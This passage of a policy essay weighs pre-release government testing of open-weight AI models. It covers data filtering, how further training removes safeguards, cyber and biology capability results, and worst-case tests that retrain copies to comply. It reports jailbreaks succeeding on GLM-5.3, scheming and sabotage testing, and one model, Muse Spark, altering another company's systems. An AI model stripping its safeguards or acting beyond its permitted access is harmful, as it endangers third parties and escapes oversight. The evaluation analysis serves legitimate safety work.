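Recall would matter less if developers could publish a model that stayed safe after other people modified it, which would lower p, the chance that a published model is dangerous. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model have mostly failed to keep it safe after modification, because the knowledge remains in the weights and further training makes it accessible again. Researchers have had more success by changing what the model learns initially.

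The best-known attempt is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). For some of the models, they first removed text about potentially dangerous biology, using a program that searched every document for terms on a blocklist. The strict version removed every document with at least two of these terms, a little over 8 percent of the main training set. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents for the final stage of training and restored the ones it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

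The team then asked the models biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful to a weapons maker. They had to clean up the questions first, because a model could score 46 percent on the original four-way multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer. On a harder version, where the model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't reduce their general abilities. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could.

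The study also found that a filtered model could still use the information when researchers gave it the relevant passage, so a model with a search tool may not need to have learned it. Adding another safeguard after training helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied text.

Filtering training data seems to work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing individual words and phrases with removing whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With words and phrases removed, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30.

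Filtering a model's training data withholds knowledge from all its users, including vaccine researchers. AE Studio, working with Anthropic, has tried to avoid this by keeping the knowledge in removable parts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a small module to every layer of a model for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and a rare programming language that stood in for specialized code. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared weights learn from it only some of the time. Most of the virology knowledge ends up in the module, which the developer can later delete. One training run yields 16 versions of the model because each subject's module can be kept or removed. A developer could give vetted laboratories access to the complete model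 and publish a version without the modules.

In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. Modules did better when half of the training text had no subject labels, which is closer to real training data. But the attack in this study was weak. The team retrained the models on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could do anything dangerous. Amodei called the work promising in his July post, but according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company hasn't used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

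Two studies from the autumn of 2026 give a better idea of how well such safeguards hold. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. Every 50 training steps, they took one step that made the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. The resulting model, with about a billion weights, needed 20 times as much further training as a model that was only filtered before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. For their smallest model the factor was only 3, so the method seems to work better on larger models. But the absolute amounts of training were small. The filtered model needed 100,000 tokens and the suppressed one 2.1 million, only about one ten-thousandth of the text it originally trained on.

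Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They studied models that process protein sequences instead of text, and removed viral proteins from the training data. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. But further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost at most about $80, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. They also estimated that someone with the right data and enough skill could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

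Data may be the main obstacle for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not a lot, and that anyone who can manage 100 can probably manage thousands. They put more hope in the difficulty of assembling good training material. Their biology texts came from a fairly harmless research collection that also covers other subjects and cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions. They infer that gathering good training material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and dangerous material should be harder to produce. Nobody has measured how much protection this gives.

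Filtering training data probably gives less protection against hacking, because so much about hacking is already public. It is also harder to do, because a model learns to find flaws in software from much the same material whether its user wants to fix them or exploit them. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an unsolved problem. The evidence for durable safeguards comes mostly from biology and medicine, while the US scheme selects models by their hacking ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions against relying on prevention alone once weights are public, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the real-world effectiveness of these techniques a key gap in the evidence.

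Timing is also a problem. A developer has to filter the data before training a frontier model, months before the government would see the model. If officials found a serious danger during their 30 days, the developer couldn't add this safeguard without training a new model. It could wait, sell the model only as a service, or publish it with a weaker fix. If the model had removable modules, the developer could also delete the dangerous one and publish the rest within the month, but nobody has yet built a frontier model that way.

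## How much danger an open-weight release adds

The loss L in the testing formula should include only a release's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. If a gang can already break into a hospital with last year's tools, one more model that can do the same leaves the hospital no worse off.

### Estimating marginal risk

The best-known method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. For gangs that hold hospital records for ransom, they would go roughly like this:

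1. Name the threat. "Cyberattacks" is too vague, but "small gangs that encrypt the records of rural hospitals" is specific enough to count.
2. Estimate the risk that exists already, from gangs using ordinary attack kits, closed models and older open ones.
3. List the existing defenses, such as backups and software updates.
4. Show what the new weights add. More gangs might be able to attack, more attacks might succeed, or each might do more damage.
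5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and how uncertain they are.

Suppose 200 gangs a year attack hospitals and 5 percent succeed, which makes 10 break-ins. A new open model raises their success rate to 6 percent. It also lets 100 less skilled gangs try, and 2 percent of those succeed. The total is now 14 break-ins, so the marginal risk is 4 a year. If hospitals use the same model to find their own security flaws and prevent a quarter of all break-ins, the total falls to 10.5 and the marginal risk to 0.5 a year.

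These numbers are imaginary, but they show why a benchmark score alone isn't enough to judge the added danger. A score mostly helps us estimate the rise from 5 to 6 percent, and is of little help in predicting how many new people will try or how quickly hospitals will respond.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to estimate the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Earlier studies had disagreed partly because each covered only some of the steps in assessing risk and made different assumptions. Tse and colleagues noted in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available.

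### The 2024 advice to monitor

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, reached a similar conclusion in 2024. It found that the evidence justified neither restricting open weights nor permanently ruling out restrictions. NTIA's *Recommendations* advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and consider acting if a threshold was crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Possible actions ranged from better spam filters to requiring a license before release.

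NTIA's advice against restrictions is weak support for the August exemption, because NTIA also wanted the government to define which models should "undergo pre-release testing before weights are made widely available" and wanted the results made public as far as possible. A government that followed all of this advice would have tested the strongest open models without restricting any, which is close to what including them in the voluntary framework would mean.

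The facts behind the advice have changed a good deal. NTIA warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks, whereas CAISI now evaluates leading Chinese open models within weeks of their release. The models are also much better at hacking. In 2023, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best ones could do tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience. By 2025 they had started completing tasks that typically need more than ten years. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.)

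Open models have moved closer to closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. That range is not a reliable measure of the gap today.

### How far open models trail now

Researchers measure the lag by finding a closed model with the same score as the open one and counting the time between them. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored 337 on an index of general ability, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

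Hacking ability needs to be measured separately, which AISI does with short tasks that each need a particular skill and with whole attacks on practice networks, or "cyber ranges". In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2's lag at four months on the short tasks and just under seven on the ranges. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch index to measure GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. The latest result, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026), compares Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, with a closed Anthropic model from June.

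| Source and date | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Several | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |
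| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months |

The best open models are currently about three months behind in general ability and probably about five months behind in hacking. I would not read much into the differences between neighboring rows, because small choices change these numbers a lot.

One such choice is when to measure the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later, although the model hadn't changed. The choice of test matters even more. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, but GLM-5.3 is at least half a year behind on Barry's broader index.

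Old tests also make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "every benchmark is a product of a particular era", and they think it is a mistake to use one set of tests for every generation of models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a high-school mathematics contest and Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview scored 80.

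Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts the lag between open and closed models from months into a difference in ability, measured by the length of task that a model can complete half the time. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months. Mozilla puts open models 4.4 months behind, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. The length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about eleven months if both trends continued. But forecasts like this often fail, and AISI found in December that the gap in hacking ability had stayed about the same since July.

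### What the best open models can do

The strongest open models of 2026 can carry out some complete cyberattacks without human help, though this has been shown only against weak defenses.

The clearest evidence comes from The Last Ones, a test range that imitates a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched a month later, reached step 17 and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best American closed models averaged 28.5 steps. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. The range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers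 built in a path for the attacker, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-run bank.

Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits, which are programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. The testers gave it 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

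GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, followed in August. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test by Epoch in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of the security firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. Closed models began solving some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first open model to do so, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of the 13 at least once by late October.

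Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new AISI ranges with stronger security, although neither model could complete the hardest one. This is surprising because Moonshot says it reduced the model's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If the reduction worked, a model can apparently get far through a network without being especially good at writing exploits.

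There is much less public evidence on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so the evaluation was mainly a test of safeguards.

AISI's trends report has better evidence about ability. It found that frontier models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The report dates from December 2025, and open models trail frontier models by months, so the best open models have quite possibly reached that level by now. This is a guess from general ability, and AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other subjects. Even if the guess is right, it only partly completes the fourth step of the method,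 because we would still need to know how much more these models help a would-be attacker than textbooks, search engines and older models do.

Nobody has yet caused a catastrophe with an open model. Özcan and colleagues argue that this absence "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". That seems a little too strong, since it is decent evidence of safety for models people have been using for years, though very little for one that came out in November.

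### Closed models as an early warning

The lag is a good argument for exempting open models. In 2024, NTIA described closed models as a leading indicator of what open ones would be able to do, and called the time between the two the "policymaking runway". If the government tests every strong closed model, it learns in spring what people will be able to download in autumn. Testing the open model too would take up its developer's time, and officials would learn little new.

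The argument is even simpler for American models. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger open model by Raschka's measure. The scheme can't realistically cover Kimi's developer, Moonshot. So unless Ergo is unusually good at something dangerous, its release probably added very little risk, whether or not it was tested.

But the general version of the argument rests on the doubtful assumption that equally capable models are equally dangerous. CAISI and AISI compared GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 with American closed models whose outer filters and monitoring had been switched off, and ordinary customers can't get those versions. An open model that only matches a closed one in these tests may therefore give criminals capabilities they didn't have before.

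*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple ways of getting around GLM-5.3's safeguards worked between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so it is reasonable to check their results against those of the government testers. The testers found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help in ten exploit-writing tasks that had no obviously criminal purpose. They also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

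Privacy and price also matter. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, but that an AI agent running on their own machines could help them with many tasks at once. The agent would also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model is considerably weaker, but someone could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

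Testing a closed model also doesn't reliably show what a particular open model can do. GLM-5.2 had the general ability of a closed model from December 2025 and the hacking ability of one from February 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Testing Claude also would not have revealed that Z.ai trained its next model to hack better or that Moonshot trained its next one to write fewer exploits.

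The danger also depends on how much defenders can fix in the few months before comparable open models arrive. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and at first gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that comparable open models had arrived. Five months is plenty of time to update a browser, but not much time to write and check thousands of fixes and then install them on hospital scanners and water pumps that can't easily be shut down.

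For some flaws, the months don't help defenders at all. Lee's test used fixes that Firefox's developers had published in its source code but had not yet delivered to users. An attacker can read such a fix, work out what was wrong, and attack everyone who is still waiting for the update. GLM-5.3 did this six times. Nobody could have used the spring to prepare for these flaws, because the fixes revealed them. Defenders would have to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

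A July 2026 column on Lawfare argued that the spread of such models was a reason to give up on restriction. It predicted that everyone would have a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, called the attempt to keep such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", and urged governments to concentrate on securing their systems. The prediction has held up rather well. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public four months later, although few desktop computers can run a model with roughly three trillion weights. But this is an argument against bans, not against testing, since a government that concentrates on defense has more reason to find out what the next model can break into.

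The early-warning argument is right that a closed model gives five months' notice, which is more than the 30 days a test of the open model could give. But the test can provide information about one specific model in the form people will be able to use.

### The baseline problem

Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge one release, but judging many releases this way can allow a large total increase in danger. Suppose each new open model is 5 percent more dangerous than the one before, and officials worry only about increases of 10 percent or more. Every release would pass. After ten releases, the danger would be 1.05^10 = 1.63 times its starting level, a 63 percent increase that nobody decided to accept. After fifteen, it would have more than doubled.

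The open models of 2026 improved in steps much larger than 5 percent, but the pattern is similar. Between June and November, the best open model went from reaching step 11 of The Last Ones to matching Mythos 5 on harder ranges. An official who watched only the gap between open and closed models would have seen almost no change, because closed models were improving too.

The result depends on what officials choose as the baseline:

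| Compare the tenth release with | Added danger |
|---|---|
| A closed model that is already as capable | None |
| The ninth open release | 5 percent |
| The situation before the first release | 63 percent |

The first comparison will never flag an open model as long as open models trail closed ones, however dangerous both become. The second misses danger that grows slowly. The third detects slow growth, but it counts the other nine developers' contributions against the tenth. Withholding the tenth model would only reduce the danger from 1.63 to 1.55 times the original level.

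Tse and colleagues suggest "explicit delta evaluation triggers", meaning that a large enough change should prompt a new evaluation. This would solve the problem only if officials measured the change since the last full evaluation, because a series of small changes could avoid the trigger if each were measured from the last release. With a 20 percent trigger, the fourth and eighth releases in the example would get full tests.

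A developer deciding about the tenth model can fairly say that it adds only 5 percent, but the exemption applies to every American open model that would otherwise qualify. The government should therefore compare the danger if all of those models go untested with the danger if they are tested. The difference is probably small now, because the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. It would no longer be small if an American developer took the lead.

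## What a useful test of an open-weight model must measure

A government test would help only if its results applied to the models people run. Many people doubt that they would, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and criminals would use that altered version rather than the tested one.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes and rejects this objection. MacCarthy notes that removing the safeguards sometimes takes only minutes. In one demonstration, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without safeguards how to make a dangerous virus, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't mention whether the answer was any good, which is what a government would most need to know.

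The objection that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards applies to tests of those safeguards but not to tests of capability, because removing safeguards doesn't give a model new capabilities. If a model can't help someone build a weapon even without its safeguards, it hardly matters how easily people can remove them.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) shows that testing only the ordinary version of an open-weight model can badly understate what the model can do. The team at OpenAI tested gpt-oss before its release. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that the team had retrained to comply and to be good at biology scored above the human experts' level of about 20 percent.

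MacCarthy himself replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, through distillation or fine-tuning. This reply is rather weak. Distillation produces a new model and leaves the original unchanged, and customers fine-tune closed models on the provider's computers, where the provider can watch and intervene. Even if open and closed models were exactly alike in this respect, that would only show that testing safeguards is as pointless for closed models as for open ones.

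His better argument, made elsewhere in the article, is that ordinary use is also risky. Muse Spark 1.1 still had its safeguards when it altered another company's systems. Most businesses that download an open model have no reason to remove its safeguards, so testing the published version provides information about the accidents they may have. The objection applies only to deliberate misuse.

### Estimating the worst case

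For a closed model, the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds is roughly the rate at which the model can do the task times the share of attempts that get past the provider's filters, monitoring and refusals. If a model can do a harmful task 40 percent of the time and 5 percent of attempts get past these safeguards, about 2 percent of attempts succeed.

Publishing the weights raises b to nearly 1, because attackers can run the model without any of those defenses. They can also increase a through further training and better tools. If training raised a to 60 percent, the success rate would go from 2 percent to 60 percent. A tester who assumed those defenses still applied and measured only the model's original ability would underestimate the success rate by a factor of 30.

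Testers have to try modified versions of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues point out that even fine-tuning for innocent purposes can bring out harmful behavior, and that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard. Developers can at best hope to increase the amount of training and data this takes.

A test of the most a model could do must still assume some limit on the attacker's resources, since an attacker with unlimited money could train a new model and ignore the published one. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recommends that developers describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time before they start testing. A developer that has already seen the results can always choose to describe an attacker too unskilled to use the model. Medical researchers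 register their plans before a trial for much the same reason.

However careful the testers are, a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability more convincingly than it can rule one out. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better tool or another week. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

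### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, good data and expertise in training models, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training software. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b only to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They trained other copies to be as good as possible at biology or at hacking.

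The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. If the modified gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it should also be below the threshold.

| Test | Result for the modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the other three |
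| Four biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About level with o3, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 3 points below o3 |
| Five practice networks | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

The extra training helped a lot in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. It made little difference to hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional puzzles. An attacker searching a copy of some software at home might tolerate that, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

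OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do, and it published the weights. The test was serious and is still a good model for others. But its conclusion depended partly on lucky timing, because the same weights would have looked more dangerous if OpenAI had finished a little earlier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Two stronger Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, were released partway through the assessment, and gpt-oss no longer stood out.

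Some of the shortcuts made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. For example, OpenAI compared a modified gpt-oss with rival models it hadn't retrained. Other shortcuts made gpt-oss look safer, such as training the hacking copy only on puzzles, never on real undiscovered flaws, and giving it fairly simple tools. OpenAI described its hacking scores as likely "lower bounds".

OpenAI let outside experts check its method, which is more than most developers allow. The experts made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 of the 22. METR reports that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. Recommendations counted only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days, and nobody asked METR whether OpenAI should release the model.

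METR also asked what score would have counted as High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them, so outsiders could judge how hard the test was but not what result would have stopped the release. OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker also excluded a case that METR gives as an example, in which a biology startup retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights for anyone to build on.

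### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling on July 15, 2026. The company didn't consider it a frontier model, so it mainly tested whether Inkling would add to the danger from open models that people could already download.

The company's staff tested the model for dangerous knowledge and skills in weapons and hacking, for broader misuse, and for how it responded to harmful requests involving text, images or sound in 17 languages. Four outside organizations then got early access. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested whether the model could help with hacking or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model itself.

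Thinking Machines also trained a version of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons and hacking tests again. This version performed about as well as existing open models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models posed.

Inkling is probably not much more dangerous than GLM-5.2, the Chinese model Z.ai had published a month earlier, because it is weaker. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) shows GLM-5.2 ahead on most general tests, including command-line tasks, where it scores 82.7 percent to Inkling's 63.8.

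The public evidence for the conclusion is thin, however. The model card includes refusal scores, which measure safeguards that anyone can remove. On one test of adversarial prompts, Inkling scored 78 percent, compared with 36 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96 for Claude Fable 5. But Thinking Machines withheld the scores on which its conclusion depends, those for ability in biological weapons and hacking. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

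Thinking Machines' worst-case test also seems to have been milder than OpenAI's. The company describes training its model to comply with harmful requests, but not to get better at harmful tasks. The gpt-oss results suggest that training for harmful skills matters more in biology than in hacking.

| | gpt-oss (2025) | Inkling (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Modified versions | Trained to comply, and to excel at biology or hacking | Trained to comply |
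| Role of outsiders | Reviewed the method, and SecureBio also tested the model | Four organizations tested the model |
| Loss of control | Not part of the worst-case study | Tested by Apollo Research |
| Published scores for dangerous abilities | Yes | No |
| Conclusion | Small added risk in biology | No material added risk |

Thinking Machines held back a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had tested that too, and reached the same conclusion two weeks later. According to the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the smaller model does better than the larger one on several programming tests, and a compressed version runs on a single high-end chip instead of four. A government that selected models purely by ability would miss this difference in hardware. Of two equally capable models, the one that runs on cheaper equipment is available to more people.

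### What government testers could add

Both companies had to guess what real attackers are like. The NSA has much better information about who is trying to break into American networks, what tools they have and where they get stuck. It can use this information to choose realistic tasks, and it can keep them secret. Secrecy makes the test harder to cheat on, because developers can't train a model on tasks they haven't seen, but it also stops outside researchers from checking whether the tasks are any good.

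Government testers are also more independent than reviewers who need the developer's permission to publish. But they are not independent of politics, and this administration very much wants American open models to succeed. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI's previous director, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out after four days.

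Comparison across developers may be the most useful thing the government can offer. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a handful of other models. To estimate general ability, CAISI puts 35 models and 15 benchmarks on a single scale. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of completing the task is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50 percent. CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model completes a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should succeed about 91 percent of the time. This method can compare models that took different tests, including models released years apart. CAISI can also get American closed models with their outer filters switched off, which a small open-weight developer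 probably can't get from its competitors.

CAISI has not yet shown that it does worst-case testing. It tested GLM-5.2 only with the refusals that Z.ai had trained into it. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it compared, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. This may not matter much for hacking, since GLM-5.2 never refused to write exploits, and neither refusal training nor a lack of extra practice had been holding gpt-oss back. In biology, testing only the published version could give a completely wrong answer, as the zero for gpt-oss shows.

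### Whether 30 days is enough

CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, about three weeks after Z.ai published the model. UK AISI and CAISI released joint test results for Kimi K3 a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. They could do this because Moonshot sold access to the model first. But they called the results preliminary and tested only hacking, and they based K3's overall hacking score on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

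Thirty days is therefore enough for a standard test of capability, but probably too short for the government to do what OpenAI did. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, and OpenAI, working with its own model and training software, set aside 14 just to act on its reviewers' suggestions. Government testers would have to learn to retrain an unfamiliar model, do it well, run the tests and write up the results. The obvious solution is for the developer to do the retraining beforehand and hand over the modified copies with the original. Even then, if testers found a problem in the fourth week, there would be no time to fix the model and test it again.

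Testers in a hurry also tend to underestimate models. They usually limit how many tokens a model may use on each attempt, which keeps costs down and makes comparisons fair. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the typical limit. Models solved about 8 percent of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The Decoder reported a similar result from Lyptus Research. With 2 million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. With 10 million, it did as well on tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours.

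UK AISI found that each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. The extra testing is affordable, since an average run at the higher limit cost around $10, though a proper evaluation needs many runs.

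A pass is much weaker evidence that a model is safe when the test's limits are too low. In the earlier worked example, the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. If low limits mean that the test catches only 40 percent of dangerous models, a pass lowers that chance only to 1.3 percent.

No test can include tools that don't exist yet. If the price of computing halved every year, an attacker with a fixed budget could afford twice as many tokens each year. If UK AISI's pattern also held, success on the example task would rise by about 5 points a year without any change to the weights. New training data and better software would raise it further. Testers can allow for these gains by treating a score just below the threshold as a failure. The government can also retest an open model after publication whenever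 better tools appear, although by then the results can help only defenders.

### Dangers that a hacking benchmark misses

The NSA's benchmark would have been a poor way to decide whether gpt-oss needed testing. OpenAI found the model strongest in biology, where the modified version roughly matched o3 and beat most other open models. In hacking, it couldn't complete any of the practice networks without hints. A scheme that selected models by hacking ability would probably have excluded gpt-oss from testing, and so missed its biology capabilities, which worried OpenAI most.

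The same is true of loss of control. Apollo Research tested Inkling for deception and sabotage, and Thinking Machines reported that the model was well below the frontier in this area. The order would not require anyone to repeat such a test on a stronger model. These risks depend on how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do, so testers should examine both the version that ordinary users will run and the modified ones.

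The government could fix this without changing who takes part, by adding biology and loss of control to the tests it runs once a developer has handed over a model. That would take some staff time and expertise. But a model that is dangerous only in biology would still never reach the testers unless the designation changed.

### What a voluntary test can change

MacCarthy thinks reviews can't constrain developers unless the government bans models that fail. Under the current scheme, a developer could get an alarming result and still release the model the next day.

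Developers sometimes act on bad results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which a model met or approached thresholds for giving dangerous help, most notably with radiological weapons. The developer retrained the model, updated its content filters and tested again, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. An open-weight developer would find this harder because users can leave out the filters and reverse the retraining. It might have to delay publication or offer the model only as a service.

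The gpt-oss and Inkling cases are weaker evidence that tests change decisions, because both companies got the results they hoped for and nobody knows what they would have done with worse ones. A government warning might influence a developer more than an internal one, especially if the developer would later have to explain ignoring it. But the warning has to be specific enough to act on, and a small laboratory may have nobody with the security clearance to read the details.

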